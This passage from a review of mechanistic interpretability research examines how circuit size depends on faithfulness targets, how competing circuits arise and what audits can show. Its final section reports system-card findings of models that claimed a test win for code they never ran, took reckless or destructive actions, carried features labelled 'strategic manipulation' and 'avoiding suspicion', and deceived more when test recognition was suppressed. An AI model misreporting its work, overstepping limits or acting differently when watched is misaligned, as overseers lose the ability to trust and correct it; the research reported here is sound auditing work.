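| Wu and Barez, best of ten | Llama-3.2-1B, 386,713 | One exam question at a time | Average score of 0.6 | 5,000 (1.3%) |

A circuit that covers half of a model may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a large mechanism. Part of the improvement could be luck, since picking the best of ten circuits on one question favours accidental matches. But when Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits for one IOI sentence, all shared 66 edges, which is some evidence of a common core.

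The CodeLlama circuits are a very small share of the graph and almost as accurate as the model. With instructions, the model is right on 82% of expressions and the circuit on 79.25%. If every answer is either True or False, their 90% agreement implies that the circuit repeats about 80% of the model's mistakes. This is good evidence that the circuit behaves like the model on this task, since two systems with similar accuracy could make different mistakes.

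The circuit is still not an explanation anyone can read. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small region of the circuits and say that interpreting circuits in such a large model remains difficult. The graph also treats each MLP as a single node, although each one has over 200 million weights.

### How size depends on the faithfulness target

Elimadi compared circuits in two versions of GPT-2 small that started from the same weights and trained on the same billion tokens. One trained normally, while the other trained against an attack that slightly shifted its input token vectors in whatever direction hurt its predictions most. Both still solve over 99% of IOI sentences.

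The table gives the number of edges each version needed to reach a given level of faithfulness on IOI, out of 32,491:

| Faithfulness | Standard version | Adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 85% the two models are tied, and at 95% the standard model's circuit is eight times larger. The standard model's IOI circuit grows from 3% of the graph at 85% faithfulness to 49% at 95%, with the same model, task, graph and search method, so neither size means much without its faithfulness target.

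Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so these counts are upper bounds. The standard model's circuit at 95% has between 8,001 and 16,000 edges, and the circuits that tie at 85% could differ by several hundred edges. But the gap at 95% is too large to come from the choice of sizes, and it appeared again when the two versions were trained on a different collection of text.

On Greater-Than, the adversarially trained model also had the smaller circuit, needing 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness where the standard model needed 8,000. This comparison is weaker because the adversarially trained model is worse at the task. It scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the standard model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its circuit may be smaller simply because there is less behaviour to reproduce.

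A curve of faithfulness against size shows how a model's behaviour is distributed over its edges, which a single number can't show. The standard model's curve rises quickly and then flattens. About 1,000 edges recover most of the behaviour, and the next ten percentage points require thousands more. This suggests that a few strong edges produce most of the behaviour and many weak ones each add a little, although a search that ranks the weak edges badly could produce the same shape. The adversarially trained model's curve starts more slowly but keeps climbing.

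Summarizing the curve by the area under it hides this again. The area is 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the other, which makes the standard model look easier to explain. But if the circuit must reproduce 95% of the behaviour, the other model looks easier to explain.

### Heads, neurons and learned features

The sizes so far count connections between whole heads and whole MLPs. Researchers can also build circuits from learned features, such as those of an SAE, which are individually easier to interpret. Counting features and counting edges can give different answers about which model is simpler. Elimadi trained SAEs on one layer of each GPT-2 version and estimated how much each feature affected IOI. It took 343 features to account for 90% of the total estimated effect in the standard model and 276 in the adversarially trained one. At 85% faithfulness, however, the two models' circuits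 have the same number of edges.

Circuits made entirely of learned features can be very large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI note that earlier circuits of SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are more compact. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect several later layers. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

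An attribution graph describes the transcoder, which is an imperfect copy of the model. Wu and Barez point out that such substitutes often fail to reconstruct the model's activations accurately. The graphs also don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, as Gao and colleagues note, and researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt to get a clean result. A graph with few nodes is therefore a small explanation of only the part that the transcoder reproduces, and its size means little unless researchers also report how much it leaves out.

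Neurons avoid the problem of reconstruction because they are part of the model itself. Many researchers had moved away from them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which suggested that neuron circuits would be large and hard to read. Senthil Kumar cites a 2026 paper by Arora and colleagues whose title states the opposite, *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*. If this holds for many behaviours, researchers can find small, fine-grained circuits without training a substitute for the model, though they would still have to work out what each neuron does.

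### Training a model with very few connections

Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

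The models learned to predict Python code. To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They searched for the fewest nodes that could do each task, with every other node fixed at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

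In these circuits, each node is a single neuron or a single channel (one of the numbers that a head or the residual stream carries), and each edge is a single weight. The circuits are far more detailed than circuits of whole heads, so their edge counts are not comparable with those for CodeLlama.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that was equally good at predicting code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, whatever target loss the researchers chose. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single target.

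They also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and they explained completely how it works, down to individual weights. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output.

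The main drawback of sparse models is that they need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. Even in the best case, they expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits at this level of detail.

### A failure that researchers predicted from a circuit

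Another circuit predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on length. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a simple list and 0.2 for a nested one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should misclassify it as a simple list.

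Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model. As predicted, the model failed on long nested lists, closing them with one bracket instead of two. They could also cause the reverse error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list to raise the average.

This is strong evidence for the explanation. The researchers used the mechanism to predict how the model would behave on a new kind of input, and a person can follow their reasoning without running the network. The explanation meets the stricter version of the predictive view, which excludes copies and black boxes.

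Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may count brackets by averaging too, but the failure could have another cause, so it is weaker evidence about how they work.

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but the channels that Gao and colleagues described have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Attention channels and neurons that they left out add another 1,217 connections. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

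### Retraining a model to shrink one circuit

Circuit Condensation, a method Senthil Kumar introduced in 2026, retrains an existing model to do one task through fewer edges. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies what the heads and MLPs compute.

Each round has four steps:

1. Use EAP-IG to rank the remaining edges.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
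3. Train the adapter until the circuit's output is close to the original model's.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and the retrained model is at most 5% worse at predicting other text. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar ran this three times for each of four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. The circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. On average, they were 8.1 times smaller than the circuits that EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

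| Behaviour | Average reduction | Typical size, smallest to largest across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 times | 4 to 169 edges |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 5.1 times | 125 to 1,054 edges |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 3 to 404 edges |
| Choosing variable names in Python documentation | 2.7 times | 3 to 1,877 edges |

The retraining accounts for most of the reduction. When Senthil Kumar repeated the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. Some condensed circuits are also larger than they need to be. For the documentation task, accuracy was often still perfect when the limit on other text stopped the search.

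Senthil Kumar tried every possible subset, 5,952 in all, of 19 condensed circuits with up to 13 edges. Eleven of the circuits had no smaller faithful subset, so they are subset-minimal, although a circuit made of other edges could be smaller. Most of the others had one to three edges more than they needed, but in the worst case the search kept 12 edges when three were enough. The corresponding circuits in the original models were all too large for this test, since the smallest had 68 edges.

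In these main experiments, the largest share of the graph that condensation typically kept was 22%, or 453 of 2,041 edges, for verb agreement in GPT-2 small. This was one of the two cases in which EAP-IG found a smaller circuit in the original model, here with 240 edges. In tests of the method, Senthil Kumar cut edges in random order and typically got circuits 50 times larger. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit had 1,484 edges instead of 58. Trying to cut the most important edges first removed none, because every cut failed the checks.

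The share of edges a circuit keeps also depends on the graph. In an earlier experiment, Senthil Kumar treated all the heads in a layer as one part, which gives GPT-2 small only 325 edges. The condensed IOI circuit had 13 of them, or 4%, but the circuit for verb agreement had 227, or 70%. Condensation kept most of the model for agreement, so we learn little from it about which connections matter for that task.

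### Whether a retrained circuit explains the original model

A condensed circuit belongs to the retrained model. To use it to explain the original model, we need evidence that both models do the task in the same way.

One piece of evidence is that the two models rely on many of the same edges. Senthil Kumar compared each condensed circuit with the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model. The EAP-IG circuit typically contained every edge of the condensed one, while a random set of edges would have had an overlap of 8%. So condensation mostly keeps edges that already seemed important. But Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the same edge could carry different information after retraining, because the adapter changes what the parts at either end of it compute.

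The condensed circuits also gave outputs close to the original model's, typically choosing the same answer on 96.5% of test examples, with a KL divergence of 0.215 between their predictions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the divergence was only 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate 256-edge circuit from the original model. But the training minimized this same divergence, so the lower value mainly shows that the training worked, not that the retrained circuit describes the original model better than a part of that model does. A black box trained to imitate the original model could do equally well without sharing its mechanism.

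Senthil Kumar also tested whether the circuits could predict the original model's mistakes. The scoring is the same as for Huang and colleagues' predictions, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Circuit | Median score over 11 combinations of model and behaviour |
|---|---|
| Condensed | 0.894 |
| From the original model, cut to the same number of edges | 0.645 |
| From the original model, at its full size | 0.981 |

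The condensed circuit predicted mistakes better than the original model's circuit of equal size in 10 of the 11 cases. This helps someone who can inspect only a few hundred edges. However, the comparison favours condensation, because cutting a circuit far below the size at which it was faithful may leave it unable to do the task. At full size, the original model's circuits predicted mistakes better in every case, but they had 1.3 to 500 times as many edges. In four cases the full-size circuit was the entire graph, which predicts the model's mistakes perfectly by definition.

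IOI allows a more direct test, because Wang and colleagues had already described a 26-head mechanism for it in GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. The equally accurate circuit from the original model has 61, including 25 of the 26. Condensation therefore removes many heads with no known role, but the condensed circuit also lacks nine that have one, including three of the eight backup name movers. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would underestimate how well the original model tolerates damage.

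Senthil Kumar then tested how closely each version follows the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed by changing the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Under that algorithm, the change should make the model switch to the other name. The switch happened in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the equally accurate circuit from the original model, and 64.5% in the original model itself.

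The algorithm thus fits the retrained circuit much better than the model the circuit is supposed to explain. Senthil Kumar cautions that circuit size may affect this test. In the full model, for example, information can reach the output by routes that the intervention doesn't touch. But those routes are part of how the original works. Condensation seems to turn a messy mechanism into a cleaner one that resembles it, which makes the main steps easier to see but can hide the exceptions.

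The size of a condensed circuit is also a poor measure of how large the original mechanism is. For IOI in one three-billion-parameter Llama model, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave circuits of between 8 and 267 edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar also tried choosing the edges and training the adapter at the same time, which gave a circuit of five edges instead of 58, within the same limits on accuracy and other text. This method is less reliable, since it found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but its successes show that the number of edges depends heavily on the training.

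The edge count also leaves out the adapter. In GPT-2 small, the adapter has 2.36 million weights, or about 38 million bits at 16 bits per weight, while a list of 58 edges takes only a few hundred bits. Someone who has the original model needs both the adapter and the edge list to reconstruct the condensed circuit. By description length, a condensed circuit is therefore a much larger explanation than its edge list alone, unless researchers can summarize what the adapter changed.

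A condensed circuit is most useful as a guide to where to look in the original model. Researchers can propose what each of its few edges does, then repeat the experiments on the original weights. If the original model responds differently, as it often did in the S-inhibition test, they have found something the small circuit leaves out.

Gao and colleagues tried a version of this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second task, changing a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two hand-picked examples, but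 they test the explanation on the model it is meant to explain.

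## Whether a small circuit is the explanation when many others fit

A behaviour can have several small, faithful circuits that share few parts. If it does, a circuit can't be identified as the mechanism just because it is small and faithful. The XOR network was designed to have several such circuits, but researchers have also found many competing circuits in trained networks, including language models.

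### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. Researchers generally look for explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Others propose an algorithm, then look for network states that match its variables, as in causal abstraction.

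Méloux and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned the XOR of two bits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. Then they listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A neuron's activation is a number, so someone has to decide which values count as a logical 1. For example, a neuron that adds two bits outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as a logical 1, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

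They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. They tried only two algorithms for the algorithm-first approach. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons. Most of these explanations conflict, because they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. How freely the reader can choose cut-offs affects the number of readings but not the number of circuits.

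As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason so many explanations fit. A language model has far more neurons but also performs far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations to expect there.

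### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search learns which edges to keep while setting all the others to zero. Once it has found one circuit, they run it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. On IOI, this gave two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
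| Edges, and share of the graph | 1,158 (3.6%) | 1,289 (4.0%) |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

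Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for one task and that all of them are active in normal operation. The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt this. The network without circuit A still contains all but 96 of circuit B's edges, yet it does no better than guessing. Either the shared edges are essential, or B works only when the rest of the network is inactive. B's success in isolation therefore doesn't show that the intact model relies on B.

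Accuracy is also a lenient test, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. A stricter target seems to leave fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning method. The smallest overlap between circuits from different random starts was 6% when the goal was only to pick the right name, and 34% when it was to match the model's probabilities for every word.

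The circuits may also share a common core. Across 20 runs of the main search, they had 929 edges on average. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues then found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues identify head 10.7 as one of two heads that work against the right answer. The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that control the head's attention, so the head presumably attends to every token equally. It would then suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once, and the model would favor the right name. If so, we learn very little from this circuit about how the intact model chooses the name.

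Even these three edges are not individually essential, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate. But when they searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, they found sparse circuits that worked without any of the three.

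### How circuits change with the data and the method

Circuits also vary when nobody is trying to make them differ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests two properties that faithfulness doesn't cover. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter for every example of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

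The study used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models with two to four billion parameters. Each circuit contained the top 10% of the model's parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

| | Whole heads and MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
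| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples, but largely because the same components matter for every task. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of sparse autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

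We can reject a copy of the network as an explanation of one behaviour without appealing to its size, because the copy isn't specific to that behaviour. It is perfectly consistent, but it is the same for every task, so we can't learn from it what is particular to any of them.

Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching, which scores parts much as EAP-IG does but replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves total importance from layer to layer. At the level of whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

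Arbitrary details of a search method can also change which circuit it finds. ACDC, an older method, goes through the edges from the output back to the input and deletes those that make little difference. The order in which it visits the heads within a layer has no meaning in the model, but when Chen and colleagues changed only that order, they got substantially different circuits for IOI.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) trace part of the problem to how researchers score edges. An edge's importance for a task is its average effect across inputs. Méloux and colleagues calculated this effect exactly on each input for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and found that it varied widely between inputs. Faster methods such as EAP-IG add errors, and a cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits.

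### One task can have several mechanisms

Some of this variation reflects real differences in how the model handles its inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a search for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentences' templates, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Averaging over all the templates would combine the two groups into one circuit that may not describe either group.

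Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this kind of mixture on purpose. One task was addition, and the other was to read what each box contains and then name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with examples of one task, the other, or both, and kept 5% of the edges each time.

| Examples in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
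|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit is faithful on both tasks. About 98% of its edges are in at least one of the separate circuits. A faithful circuit can therefore contain two mechanisms, and this can't be detected from its score.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, difficulty or subject of a task's examples without changing the task, and found a circuit for each version. Each circuit worked on the other version's examples in 43 of 136 pairs of versions, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In a Qwen model, for instance, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that version but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

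The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of distinct mechanisms, since a one-way failure might only mean that one version needs everything the other needs, plus something more. Overlap predicted poorly which circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that worked both ways, 55% for those that worked one way and 45% for those that failed both ways.

### Different edges that do the same work

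If overlap predicts so poorly whether circuits transfer, a low overlap may not mean that two circuits are different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data.

The experiment covered four ranges of word frequency, plus a control condition that sampled common words more often. Running ACDC on three separate sets of examples for each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models, produced 75 circuits. Each circuit was compared with 100 random sets of the same number of edges and did better than all of them.

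The circuits still differed considerably. Average overlap ranged across models from 39% to 80% for circuits from the same condition, and from 37% to 76% for circuits from different conditions. Drawing a new sample of equally common words therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words' frequency did.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. Edges that did something special for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words, but the added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

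To check that their method could detect distinct mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these transformers, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

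This is good evidence that these models copy common and rare words in the same way. It is weaker evidence that circuits with different edges usually share a mechanism, because the experiments cover only two simple tasks and one family of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Transfer also can't prove that two circuits work alike, since two different methods can both give the right answer on every input.

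In a further test, Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between conditions, and the model's answer nearly always changed to match. But the swap worked best at or near the last layer, where the state already contains the answer, so the test provides little evidence about how the model computed it.

Makou and colleagues found that trying to remove the differences by drawing the circuits as whole components instead of single edges can hide failures. They took the edges common to all conditions and scored them again with every outgoing edge of the same components switched on. Measured accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, it rose from 12% to about 97%, because the test included edges that the search had rejected.

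### Whether larger circuits are more stable

Larger circuits overlap more by chance alone. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of the edges, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 5% when each covers a tenth of the graph, 33% when each covers half, and 100% when both are the whole network. A copy of the model is therefore perfectly stable, just as it is perfectly faithful.

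Between these extremes, the evidence is mixed. When Li and Subramani enlarged their circuits of attention heads and MLPs from 10% to 30% of the components, median consistency rose from 88.6% to 98.0%. But when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI sentences, the circuits found by attribution patching overlapped less as they grew.

Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's share of the graph and the fraction of its edges that appeared in every condition when they pooled all five models, but the correlation within a single model averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between models, so it gives no reason to expect a larger circuit in the same model to be more stable.

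One possible reason for the mixed results is that larger circuits include more weak edges, whose ranking changes easily. Makou and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked the edges again with EAP-IG. Edges that appeared in only one condition were mostly near or below the cut-off, while those that appeared in every condition ranked well above it.

### What each response would need

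More interventions can help researchers choose between competing circuits only if the circuits imply different results. A direct test of circuits A and B would be to remove the 1,193 edges that belong only to B. If A is the mechanism, the model should still do the task. Researchers would also need to limit how a circuit can be mapped to an algorithm, because an unrestricted mapping can make almost any algorithm fit. Stricter tests can also require a larger circuit, as when Bushnaq and colleagues' "princess" circuit grew from six parts to 150, so the one circuit that passes every test may no longer be small.

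Another option is to report every minimal circuit instead of choosing one. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, trained a search program to do this. It proposes a batch of circuits at a time, and each proposal earns credit only for what the others in the batch don't already cover. They applied it to exam questions in Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 476 heads and MLPs. For three subjects it found 14, 10 and 8 circuits, each of which failed if they removed any single component. Few components were common to a whole family:

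| Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A family like this separates the components that every known circuit needs from those that have substitutes. But this separation is reliable only if the family is complete, which nobody can check in a language model. On logic problems with known answers, the same method found about two-thirds of the minimal sets. The Qwen circuits also did much worse on questions the search hadn't used, scoring only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means behaving like the full model. During the search, they had to score at least 0.8.

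A complete family of minimal circuits could also be too long to read. If a behaviour needs one edge from each of 20 pairs of interchangeable edges, it has over a million minimal circuits. To be useful as an explanation, the family would need a summary such as "one edge from each of these 20 pairs", which describes them all.

Méloux and colleagues recommend treating the search for a circuit as statistical estimation. Researchers would repeat the whole search on many resampled datasets and report how much the circuits overlap and vary in faithfulness. They could also keep only the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

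Better edge scoring would also help. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the real one. The method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead weights the gradient at each step by how much the signal changed during that step. Its circuits were at least as stable across new samples as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

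Error bars would show which edges a search finds reliably, but they measure only how much one procedure's results vary. With unlimited data, EAP-IG would converge on one circuit and relevance patching might converge on another, even though sampling error would be close to zero for both.

Finally, researchers could accept that several explanations are true together. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Competing circuits usually aren't equivalent, because they imply different results when someone removes an edge that only one of them contains. Circuits A and B can each be enough to do the task, but at most one can be the full list of edges the model uses.

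Several explanations can also be true together if each covers different inputs. Rai and colleagues propose sorting a task's examples by which edges matter for them and then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking whether each circuit fails on the other groups' examples. To explain the model's behaviour on a new input, researchers would also need a way to tell which group the input belongs to.

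## What an audit that cites a mechanism has to show

An auditor may cite a mechanism to support a conclusion about a model, for example that it recognized a test or ignores where a loan applicant lives. Depending on the conclusion, the auditor may need a complete account of the behaviour or no circuit at all.

### Contributing, sufficing and excluding everything else

An auditor can make three claims about a part of a model:

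- This part contributes to the behaviour.
- This part suffices for the behaviour.
- Nothing else produces the behaviour.

To test whether a part contributes to a behaviour, the auditor changes that part and nothing else in the model. The part contributes if the behaviour changes more than it does after similar changes elsewhere. The part can be as small as a single direction in one layer, and the auditor doesn't need to know what else is involved. A negative result is less informative, because backup components may take over and hide the part's role, as backup heads did for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

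To test whether a part suffices, the auditor keeps it and ablates everything else, which is the usual test of faithfulness. The result holds only for the inputs and the kind of ablation tested.

An auditor who claims that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour has to show that the circuit is complete, which a faithfulness test doesn't check. If a circuit has 1% of the model's edges, the other 99% could contain a second circuit that produces the same behaviour, so a smaller circuit leaves the auditor more of the model to examine.

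The claim that no other mechanism produces the behaviour matters most when an audit is supposed to reassure people. A developer who finds a mechanism for deception can show that it contributes and perhaps remove it. But to conclude that the model no longer deceives anyone, the developer has to show that the model has no other mechanism for deception. Tests of behaviour have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

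### What developers infer from a model's internals

System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. Several of Anthropic's recent cards include evidence from inside the model. Most of this evidence is about what the model represents or which representations contribute to its behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, gives a detailed example. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces an English description of the model's activation at one token. A Claude-based investigator used the NLA to search transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

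In one transcript, the model wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. At the tokens where the model reported this, the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, a simulated user confided in the model over many months. The conversation never mentioned graders, but the NLA described parts of it as an exercise that someone was scoring.

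Anthropic inferred that the model represented its test result as invented and the conversation as an evaluation. The company listed ten such patterns, judged them consistent with earlier models, and found no sign of significant misalignment. The analysis does not give the size of any mechanism or an estimate of how much of the model's internal activity the descriptions capture.

A description of an activation is not enough to support any of the three claims, because a model can represent something that has no effect on what it does. This hardly matters for the invented test result, since the transcript confirms that no test took place. It matters more for another of the ten patterns, in which the model seemed to settle on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, because that is a claim about causes. Researchers could test it by changing the early activation to see whether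 the action changes, then changing the written reasoning to see whether the action stays the same.

Anthropic studied transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The examples are evidence that these patterns occur, but they don't establish how common the patterns are, whether they occur in unflagged transcripts, or whether they persist in the released model.

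Other cards support similar claims. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers trained an SAE on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, they used gradients to select the most influential features, and labelled some of them "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An SAE on one layer can miss anything the model represents only in other layers.

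Anthropic has also altered activations as well as reading them. It looked for representations indicating that Mythos Preview recognized a test without mentioning it, then suppressed them to see whether the behaviour changed (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social's summary, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. This is evidence that the representations contribute to the model's honesty in tests, so it may be less honest elsewhere than the tests suggest. The inference doesn't depend on the size of the mechanism, but it requires a comparison with the effect of suppressing unrelated representations by the same amount.

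Researchers can check an auditing method by training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether the method finds it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) among the field's practical advances. Because the researchers know the right answer, success is good evidence that the method can detect an objective of that kind. But finding the planted objective is no evidence that the model has no others.

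### What regulators ask for

The regulations that Lan and colleagues review ask for explanations without specifying a mechanism. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't make clear how much transparency this takes, as guidance on it acknowledges. In a 2023 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refused someone because of their spending had to identify the specific behaviour responsible. The US Food and Drug Administration has acknowledged that the AI medical devices it authorizes often offer little explanation of their predictions.

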